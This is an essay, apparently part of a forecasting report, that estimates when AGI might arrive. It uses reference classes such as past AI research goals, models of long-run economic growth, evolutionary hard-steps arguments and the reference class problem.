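AGI should take longer than a typical goal on the list, because it has to perform virtually any cognitive task and so can't arrive before the hardest of those goals is reached. If each of 12 independent goals had a 1/63 chance of success every year, any one of them would take 63 years on average, but reaching all 12 would take nearly 200.

The goals aren't independent, though, because deep learning contributed to all six successes since 2016. AI has also met most of the cognitive goals in the table. Three of the four remaining goals, football, driving and housework, need a machine that acts in the physical world, which Davidson's definition doesn't require. The fourth, translation, may already count as a success.

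The list covers only goals that researchers could specify and score, not everything AGI has to do, so nearly finishing it would not by itself show that AGI is close. Nobody in 1950 set a dated goal for a machine to manage a department for a year or learn an unfamiliar job from colleagues, and such tasks are much harder to turn into a contest than chess. Simon and Newell seem to have seen the difference. In the same speech, they gave chess a ten-year deadline but predicted only that machines would handle the whole range of problems people work on "in a visible future".

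These goals are therefore more useful for setting an upper bound than for estimating the probability of AGI. AGI includes most of the goals on the list and much more, so someone in 1956 should have thought it less likely to arrive in any given year than a typical goal. A first-trial probability above 1/63 is hard to defend on this record, which limits the prior chance of AGI by 2036 to about 7%.

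## What the history of economic growth implies about timing

The history of economic growth, like the record of research goals, bears on when AGI might arrive. The world economy has grown faster and faster over the long run, and AI that does people's work might cause a further jump. In the data used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), world output growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Predicting when growth will next rise tenfold would therefore give an indirect forecast for AGI.

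Simple extrapolation of economic growth has already failed. The growth rate took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about 500 years, or one-thirteenth as long, to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern had continued, growth would have reached 30% by the middle of the 20th century, but it is still around 3%. Robin Hanson and David Roodman have built more careful models, in which growth accelerates in a few separate jumps (Hanson) or continuously (Roodman).

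### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides history into long periods, or modes, in which output doubles at fixed intervals. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually outgrows the rest. Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred ancient output from ancient population.

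If x and y are the outputs of an old and a new mode, Hanson combines them like this:

world output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs simply add up. The higher a is, the sharper the switch to the faster mode. The best fit for farming is 2.4, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it is 0.094, which means a very gradual transition.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Became the larger part in | Doublings of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
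|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 by 2000 | 144 times |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled about every 34 million years. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, more slowly than the 6.3 years in the table. He said this was because the economy was still in the middle of its transition to industry.

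To predict the speed of the next mode, Hanson divides 6.3 years by each of the past speed-ups. The economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson describes the new doubling time as measured in days. He also presented the argument to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he takes 15 years as the current doubling time, expects a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and concludes that the economy would double in a week to a month. (Those figures actually give three weeks to three months.)

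The date is harder to predict. Hanson assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of world output. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Counting only the doublings of the industrial part of output since it became the larger part gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

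The 2072 date relies partly on data about brains rather than economies, and it assumes that output would soon double much faster than every 15 years. But world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace the 16th doubling would come in about 2130.

Hanson also tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. It then predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the 20th century, but output grew 37-fold. The predicted doubling time for industry was almost the same as with the full data, but the predicted transition date was 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates, which limits its use for predicting when AGI will arrive.

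A forecaster can use the same history more cautiously by dividing the number of transitions by the number of times output has doubled. Two transitions have occurred in about 27 doublings, including 10.5 so far in the industrial period. If output keeps doubling every 19 years, the chance that a new mode begins is 4% by the end of 2036 and 25% by the end of 2100. With only two transitions to go on, half or twice that rate would fit the history only somewhat worse, and the chance by the end of 2100 would then be 13% or 44%.

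Turning this into a forecast for AGI also requires estimating the chance that AI causes the next transition. "Phase Transitions and AGI", a model described in Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, does this. It gives AGI or similarly transformative AI a 3% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100.

### Roodman's model of continuous acceleration

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled growth without separate modes. In Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the basic idea is:

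growth rate of output = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is a constant for depreciation. The exponent B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant apart from the shocks, while a positive B means that a larger economy grows faster.

Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. If one doubling takes ten years, the next takes 6.8 and the one after that 4.7. However many doublings follow, they all take no more than about 32 years in total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

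The random shocks arrive at every moment, and their typical size depends on the size of the economy. Each shock changes output and therefore all later growth, so an early plague can delay economic takeoff by centuries. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows 20 simulated histories that all start from the same output in 10,000 BC. One takes off by 3000 BC, while others still have not taken off by AD 5000.

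The model fits history well, with actual output staying mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Both the range and this chance assume that the model is correct. Adding estimates back to a million years ago moves the median to 2041. Adding those estimates and also using annual rather than ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves it to 2060.

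Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect it to. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. Davidson used the model to estimate a more realistic milestone, the first year in which output grows by more than 30%. The median estimate is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

One forecast of this type has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

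Roodman's model has also predicted recent growth badly. He tested it by fitting it to the data up to each date and then predicting the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th, so the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. Roodman writes that growth over the past 50 years has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

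This error affects the 2047 date directly. Without shocks or depreciation, the time left until output becomes infinite is:

years left = 1/(B × current growth rate)

The formula gives 28 years from 2019 only if output was growing by about 6.5% a year at the time. Output had actually grown by 3.7% a year since 2000. Using that rate moves the date to the late 2060s, even assuming that growth will start accelerating again.

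### Steady growth in the leading economies

In the richest countries, growth has hardly accelerated. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since 1870. If leading economies continue at that rate, and poorer countries gradually catch up, growth will stay far below 30% a year this century.

More than 40% of the doublings of world output since 10,000 BC have come since 1820. If doublings matter more than years, the last century and a half of steady growth is substantial evidence against another acceleration, even though it is a small part of those 12,000 years.

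Economists seem to expect the steady growth to continue. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert was 90% sure that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. However, the organisers showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention advanced AI. On average, they rated their own expertise in the subject at six out of ten.

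A good explanation of steady growth would help settle whether it will last, but steady growth is surprisingly hard to explain. In many models it happens only if a parameter has exactly the right value. Growth accelerates without limit if the value is slightly higher and dies away if it is slightly lower. Roodman points out that standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or population grows steadily.

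Davidson thinks population growth is probably the explanation, and gives this about a 75% chance. In Jones's equation, the one behind Davidson's count of researcher-years, steady progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers whenever φ, the effect of past progress on present research, is below 1:

growth rate of technology = growth rate of researchers/(1 − φ)

Economists call this a *semi-endogenous* model, because it explains technological progress as the result of research but doesn't explain population growth. Roodman cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that implies a φ of −2.1. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year, which is Davidson's figure for a typical field, technology improves by 4.3/3.1, or 1.4%, a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows towards zero.

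The same theory can explain the earlier acceleration. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, whose ideas improved technology further. After about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer, so better technology still raised incomes but no longer led to more potential inventors.

Davidson cites some evidence for the loop from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. Two random rankings of five regions would match 1 time in 120. But Eurasia may have ranked first partly because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

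US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person stayed roughly steady, which seems to contradict the population explanation. The explanation can still hold if a rising share of the population did research, but that share can't rise forever. Because population growth is slowing around the world, the explanation implies slower economic growth this century unless something other than people starts doing the research.

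### How AI workers could restart the acceleration

A richer economy can build more computers, even if its people have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, higher output would pay for more of these systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again.

Roodman illustrates how powerful such a loop is with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Reinvestment then doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, because everyone can use the same ideas at once. Output is now 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy triples every input in the next round, and output rises ninefold to 36. The loop is weaker if labour can't grow with output, but AI workers would be labour that the economy can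 produce.

Hanson adds that an innovation has to affect most of the economy to change its growth rate. Manufacturing is less than 10% of US output, so even radical nanotechnology would have a limited effect. A substitute for human labour would matter far more because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. It also takes much less time to make a machine than to raise and educate a worker.

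The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts depend on a special assumption. In Davidson's models and those of Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, once AI replaces all labour, output depends only on inputs that the economy can produce. If output is proportional to Kᵅ, where K is the total of these inputs, it accelerates towards infinity when α is above 1, but diminishing returns eventually set in if α is even slightly below 1.

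The objection is right about infinity, but it matters less for the next few decades. Suppose that α is 0.9 and technology does not improve. A thousandfold increase in K would only halve its growth rate. If AI workers had raised growth to 40% a year, it would still be about 20% after that increase, which is far larger than the expansion during the Industrial Revolution.

A better objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate and hold back the rest of the economy. Suppose people spend 10% of their working time on such tasks, and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If machines take over the other 90% at no cost, people can move to the remaining tasks, and output rises tenfold. It then stops rising until someone automates more of those tasks or makes people better at them. Bottlenecks would therefore limit the total increase, but a tenfold rise over eight years would still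 mean growth of 33% a year.

Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. We can't tell from past growth alone which will happen, because both follow from the same theory. The outcome depends on whether AI can replace nearly all workers, and an economic forecast that assumes it will isn't independent evidence about when AGI will arrive.

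### Can the ancient data distinguish a curve from a jump?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the data show a long acceleration in growth. Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a single jump would fit the data at least as well. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book.

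Roodman's output data have similar problems. He assumes that income per person was $400 a year in 10,000 BC. For dates before 1500 that have population figures but no income figures, he assumes that it rose and fell with population. As a result, his figures for average income fall after the Black Death, when historians think incomes in Europe rose. He tests for some errors by raising or lowering the early figures by as much as their estimated uncertainty, which moves the 2047 date only to 2043 or 2050. But the test shifts all the figures in the same direction, so it doesn't show what happens if some are too high and others too low.

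A commenter replying to Garfinkel accepted that the ancient figures are very unreliable. Standard estimates imply faster growth between AD 1 and 1500 than in the preceding 10,000 years, but the difference disappears if the population estimate for AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5. The commenter still preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of jumps and fits the more reliable data since 1500. But Garfinkel's view that the Industrial Revolution was a single transition lasting a few centuries could also explain much of that data.

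Garfinkel mainly argues against Kremer's claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which would make B equal to 1 in Roodman's equation. Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, and any value above zero eventually produces an explosion. Evidence against Kremer's figure is therefore not necessarily evidence against acceleration.

The dispute matters more for predicting when the next jump will come than for judging whether one is possible. If growth follows a smooth curve, a forecaster can extrapolate it, though recent growth has already fallen well below Roodman's curve. If growth comes in jumps, a forecaster has only two past cases to use in estimating the wait for the next one. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if a new mode caused the modern speed-up, another could follow. Garfinkel concludes only that there is less reason to expect an explosion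 than people might otherwise think.

### A date for transformation, not for AGI

A growth-based forecast predicts a change in the economy. Cotra defines transformative AI by such a change, as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, but AGI is defined by what it can do and what it costs. AGI could exist for years before it had that effect, since people would first have to build enough computers to run it. Many tasks are also physical, and a program that matches people at cognitive work can't do them without suitable machines.

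Suppose that AGI systems initially produce 0.1% of world output and that their output doubles every two years, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. After about 15 years, they produce 10% of world output and add only about four percentage points to annual growth. Total growth passes 30% after about 25 years, or after about nine years if their output doubles every year instead.

If only AGI could cause explosive growth, the chance of AGI by any given year would be at least as high as the chance of explosive growth by then. But AI that falls short of AGI might automate enough work to cause explosive growth, or something other than AI might cause it. AGI might also arrive without explosive growth, if physical work or a shortage of energy held the economy back. Anyone using these models to forecast when AGI will arrive therefore has to estimate the delay between AGI and its economic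 effects, and the chance that one happens without the other, which data on past growth don't provide.

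## What evolution suggests about the difficulty of intelligence

Evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once, without foresight. That is a different kind of evidence from the record of past research, which can't show whether AGI is a goal like powered flight or one like the elixir of life. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that animal intelligence should encourage AI researchers, just as birds, bats and insects were evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

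Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, engineers rerun evolution on fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom thought that even another century of improving chips would not provide enough computing power unless engineers also found ways to greatly reduce the computation required. In the second, evolution's success shows only that the problem isn't extremely hard, and engineers can solve it by any method. Engineers have some advantages over evolution, which favours intelligence only when it is worth the extra energy and slower maturation, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and can get stuck on designs that an engineer would abandon.

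Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and this is the weakest part of the argument.

### The selection problem

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever does. Anyone who asks how hard it is for such intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so we would find that it had evolved on ours in either case.

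How much we can learn from our own existence depends on which of two rules we use:

- The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, which here means a group such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. (Gott's argument about the Berlin Wall also relies on a random draw, but from moments in time.)
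- The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) adds that observers should take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Each person knows the set-up. Suppose one of them later learns that their room is one of the first ten.

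| Rule | Chance of heads before learning the room | Chance of heads after learning it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, existing is not evidence for heads or tails, but being in a low-numbered room is 100 times as likely after heads as after tails. Under SIA, existing is strong evidence for tails, and being in a low-numbered room then cancels that evidence.

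Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between the hypotheses that intelligence is easy and hard to evolve. All such beings find that evolution succeeded on their planet, whether intelligence is common or rare. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes the easy hypothesis about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one. If biologists found evidence that favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be about 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1 against it.

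That is far too much certainty to get from the fact that we exist. SIA also has the strange result that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. But SSA has a weakness too, because its answer depends on the reference class. If the class in the coin example contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the chance of heads stays at 1/2.

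*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises the astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire's argument that our existence is evidence about how likely life was to originate. Whitmire argues that a hypothesis should get credit for predicting a fact even if everyone already knew it. He rejects the view that life on Earth has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis because we already know that life is here. A defender of SSA can answer that with enough planets, even a very rare event will probably happen somewhere, and any observers will be on the planets where it did. This answer requires a big enough universe, and the roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe are far too few for an event with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

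### Hard steps

We can learn something from when evolution produced intelligence, even if we set aside the fact that it did. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve was within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime, though the two processes have little to do with each other. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, nearly all planets run out of time, and the few successes tend to come late. Carter thought the second more likely and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

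His model divides the path to intelligence into steps. A step is *hard* if its expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares this to rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen. Suppose that n hard steps have to happen in order and that each has a small constant chance per year, λ₁ to λₙ. Then:

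chance of completing all n steps within t years ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ/n!

The difficulty of the steps affects this only through the product of the λs, which is the same for every possible set of dates. Among planets that succeed within a window of T years, the product therefore cancels, and the dates are distributed like n points placed at random on a line and then sorted. This gives:

expected date of step r = r × T/(n + 1)

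expected gap between steps = T/(n + 1)

When a series of hard steps is completed before a deadline, each hard step takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is. Robin Hanson, who recalls in *New Hard Steps Results* that he noticed this in 1998, illustrates it with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Without a time limit, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among burglars who open all five within the hour, the last three locks each take an average of 0.2 to 0.3 hours. Replacing the hardest lock with one that takes a million years would barely change these figures.

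To apply the formula to Earth, let the window run from 4.5 billion years ago to a billion years from now, when the brightening Sun will make the planet too hot. With five hard steps, the expected gap is 5.5/6, or 0.92 billion years:

| Carter's candidate | Expected date, billion years ago | Date in the fossil record, billion years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesising bacteria | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Cells with nuclei | 2.7 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
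| Sexual reproduction | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Large animals | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Humans | 0.1 in the future | 0 |

Carter originally proposed only one or two hard steps, when he thought Earth had five billion years left. He now prefers five steps, or six if life began on Mars.

The fit is closer than we should expect, because the model gives equal gaps only on average. Any one planet's history should be irregular, with each date typically 0.8 to 1 billion years away from its average. On Earth, all four gaps between the candidates are at least 0.6 billion years, and five random dates would be that well spread only about 6% of the time. The most likely reason is that researchers chose the candidates partly for their spacing. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, report that Hanson and another researcher made even spacing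 a criterion for identifying hard steps.

The time left in Earth's habitable window is better evidence, because nobody chose it. If intelligence required n hard steps, the chance of completing them with at least a fifth of the window left is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for 20 and 2 in 10 billion for 100. Our evolution could therefore have depended on a few extremely improbable steps, but not hundreds.

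### Were the steps hard at all?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They gave each a log-uniform prior over its expected waiting time, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. Under this prior, there was an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of completing all four transitions in time. Updating on the dates in the fossil record lowered that probability to 0.03%.

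The fossil record rules out very fast rates because most of the transitions took hundreds of millions of years. It can't rule out very slow ones, since observers would see much the same dates if the expected wait were a trillion years or a billion times longer. The probability of extreme rarity therefore depends on the longest expected wait the prior allows. In a version with three transitions, that maximum would have to be as low as about 40 billion years for even 10% of the probability to go to rates that give a planet a better than 10% chance of completing them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that limit unrealistically low. Their view seems reasonable for the origin of life, which nobody can yet explain, but it is an assumption about chemistry and biology that the dates provide no evidence for.

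Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. A trait that seems to have evolved only once need not be improbable, though biologists often treat it that way. Other lineages may have evolved the trait and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage may also have filled the available niche, or changed the planet so that no other lineage could evolve the trait. Life itself may be an example, since photosynthesis added oxygen to the air and destroyed the conditions in which life began.

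The origin of plant cells shows how easily a second case of an evolutionary step could disappear without a trace. Biologists long thought that a complex cell had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic organ only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

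Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to oxygen levels. People can't live permanently with less than about half of today's level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. On this account, humans evolved fairly soon after the planet became habitable for them.

Carter had considered this explanation in 2007 and replied that the rise in oxygen may itself have depended on a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions had to wait for a suitable environment. This made fast rates more likely, but more than 60% of the probability still went to rates that give a planet less than a 1 in 10¹² chance of intelligent life. Mills and colleagues describe their explanation as an alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation, and say astronomers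 could test it by looking for oxygen on other planets.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for AGI, because engineers don't have to reinvent the genetic code, the cell nucleus or sex. If one of those was the step that required great luck, intelligent aliens could be extremely rare and AGI still fairly easy. The part that matters for AGI is whether evolution needed luck after the first nervous systems appeared.

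### Octopuses, crows and apes

If humans needed an ability, we should expect it to have evolved at least once among our ancestors, however unlikely that was. But our existence doesn't require it to have evolved again in another lineage. This selection effect therefore mostly doesn't bias evidence from repeated evolution, and complex cognition has evolved repeatedly.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses now use tools and remember what they learn. *Time in mind* reports that their relatives, cuttlefish, can recall where and in what circumstances they learned something, although they have no hippocampus, which vertebrates use for such memories. The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent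 a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens did as well as adult great apes on a set of similar tasks.

Birds also seem to have evolved much of the brain circuitry behind intelligence separately from mammals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a decades-long dispute over whether the main cognitive regions of bird and mammal brains come from the same ancestral structure. Recent studies in *Science* support separate origins for most of the circuitry. One of the researchers, quoted by the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, says that most excitatory neurons, which transmit information in these regions, evolved in new and different ways in each lineage, though a few cell types are ancient and shared.

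In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three ways to interpret such cases. The first is that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. The second is that the step from a chimpanzee or a crow to a human is hard. The third is that our worm-like ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible nervous system, which all these animals inherited. Eyes offer a precedent for this third possibility, since they evolved many times but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

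At most one hard step in evolution probably separates us from other apes, because our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only about six million years ago. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last one was human intelligence. Since Earth is about 4,500 million years old, the chance that any of the other four also fell in those six million years is about 4 × 6/4,500, or 0.5%.

There could still be a hard step, because such a step may happen quickly after a long wait. Language is the leading candidate. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the two real bottlenecks were the genetic code and symbolic language, because in both cases the code and its interpreter are useless without each other and have to develop together. This would explain why many animals have good memories and use tools, while only humans have open-ended language.

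Mills and colleagues doubt that even this step was hard. They point out that other species have, to some degree, nearly every ability behind human technology, and that humans may have driven rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. If the first species to develop technology usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even where intelligence evolves easily.

All this is good evidence that memory, planning and tool use can evolve without extraordinary luck once nervous systems exist. The evidence on language is much weaker because humans are the only clear case.

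### From difficulty to dates

None of these arguments includes a rate of progress that applies to engineers. Evolution took about 500 million years to get from the first nervous systems to humans, but nobody knows how many years of research that corresponds to. The evidence can still make it less likely that AGI is hard enough to take many centuries.

As an illustration, suppose someone at the end of 2026 gives a 20% probability to AGI being out of reach for at least a thousand years, and uses Davidson's calendar-year forecast for the other 80%. If the animal evidence persuades this person to halve the 20%, the forecast changes as follows:

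| Outcome | With 20% on extreme difficulty | With 10% on extreme difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| AGI by the end of 2100 | 13% | 15% |
| No AGI for another thousand years | 42% | 34% |

The chance of a very long wait falls by about eight percentage points, while the forecast for 2036 rises by only 0.3 points. Even this update may be too large for someone using Davidson's prior, because he already assumes that most experts think AGI is feasible, and they think so partly because brains exist.

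AI systems have also made parts of the argument less important. Shulman and Bostrom worried that some extraordinarily difficult piece of design might be hidden in early neurons. Artificial neural networks now prove major theorems and write software using units far simpler than living neurons, so engineers evidently don't need most of whatever is hidden there. Developers also didn't have to rerun evolution, and trained these systems with about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's estimate for evolution.

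Language matters most here because it was the most likely hard step after the first nervous systems. Language models learned it from text people had written, so their developers never had to repeat whatever rare event first produced it. Even if almost no planet evolves language, that is no longer a strong reason to think AGI is far away.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) objects that having many capabilities is different from being intelligent, because human intelligence means doing more with less. A person can learn a new task from a spoken instruction in minutes, while a monkey needs laborious training. But current models can also follow a new instruction without retraining, and GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. The objection applies better to how models acquire these abilities, which takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

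## Combining reference classes that disagree

The reference classes of technologies, mathematical conjectures, AI goals and economic growth each lead to a different forecast for AGI, so a forecaster must decide how much to rely on each. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one the forecaster uses. Hans Reichenbach, who identified probability with frequency, recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics.

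A forecaster who follows that advice can soon run out of cases. In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) asks how long the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un will live. Men in North Korea had a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother had died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Other dictators seem more relevant, especially rulers of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up Libya's nuclear programme, but Kim is the only ruler who fits that narrower description.

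*On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* (Thorn 2017) shows that preferring narrower classes gives the most accurate probabilities if the forecaster knows every frequency exactly. If the frequency for the narrow class is only a rough estimate, the forecaster has to choose between relevance and precision. For example, AI goals resemble AGI more than mathematical conjectures do, but the earlier list contained only 12 AI goals.

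Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every account of probability that gives guidance about what to believe faces the reference class problem, though people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. Someone who calls an 8% forecast a personal degree of belief still has to decide which historical record should guide that belief. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case like AGI.

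AGI fits at least five descriptions:

| AGI described as | Past cases | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| An ambitious technology | Davidson's 11 advances | 6.4%, or 2.6% with his cautious 1/300 |
| A hard research problem | Mathematical conjectures before the AI proofs | 4.0% to 4.5% |
| A goal of AI research | 12 earlier goals | 7.0% |
| A transition to faster growth | Farming and industry | 4%, if the transition and AGI come together |
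| A bold prediction of a new world | Religious and utopian beliefs | 0%, by one critic's count |

### Reference class tennis

In January 2010, a LessWrong user called taw argued that people should dismiss the technological singularity because it belongs with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had ever come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, pointed out that Robin Hanson had put much the same event in a class with the rise of farming and industry, and so expected another jump in growth. Yudkowsky added that he could choose a class too, and would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and the switch from evolution to human design. That comparison suggests that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will be far too conservative.

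Yudkowsky uses the term *reference class tennis* for disputes in which each side names the class that favours its own view and neither can show that the other's class is wrong. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

He contrasts this with students predicting when they will finish their homework. According to LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline, but on average finished one day before it, which is also when they said they usually finished. A student's past essays resemble the next one about as closely as they resemble each other, so past finishing times are a good guide to the next one. The origin of life, the invention of farming and the arrival of AGI have much less in common.

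Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought both sides should say what their categories leave out and look at how well others had done using those categories.

### Choosing, adding and testing classes

One safeguard is to choose the reference class before seeing the forecast it produces. This is hard for AGI, because most people who work on the question already have an opinion about the answer. Davidson doesn't try to do it strictly, and says he sometimes narrows down the inputs using his judgment of what forecast would be reasonable. That helps catch absurd inputs, but it makes the result depend more on what he already believed.

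Another remedy is to use many classes. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, suggests weighting each by its relevance and saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there are others. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes similar advice from Kahneman, who credits it to Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford expert on large projects. If several classes agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more.

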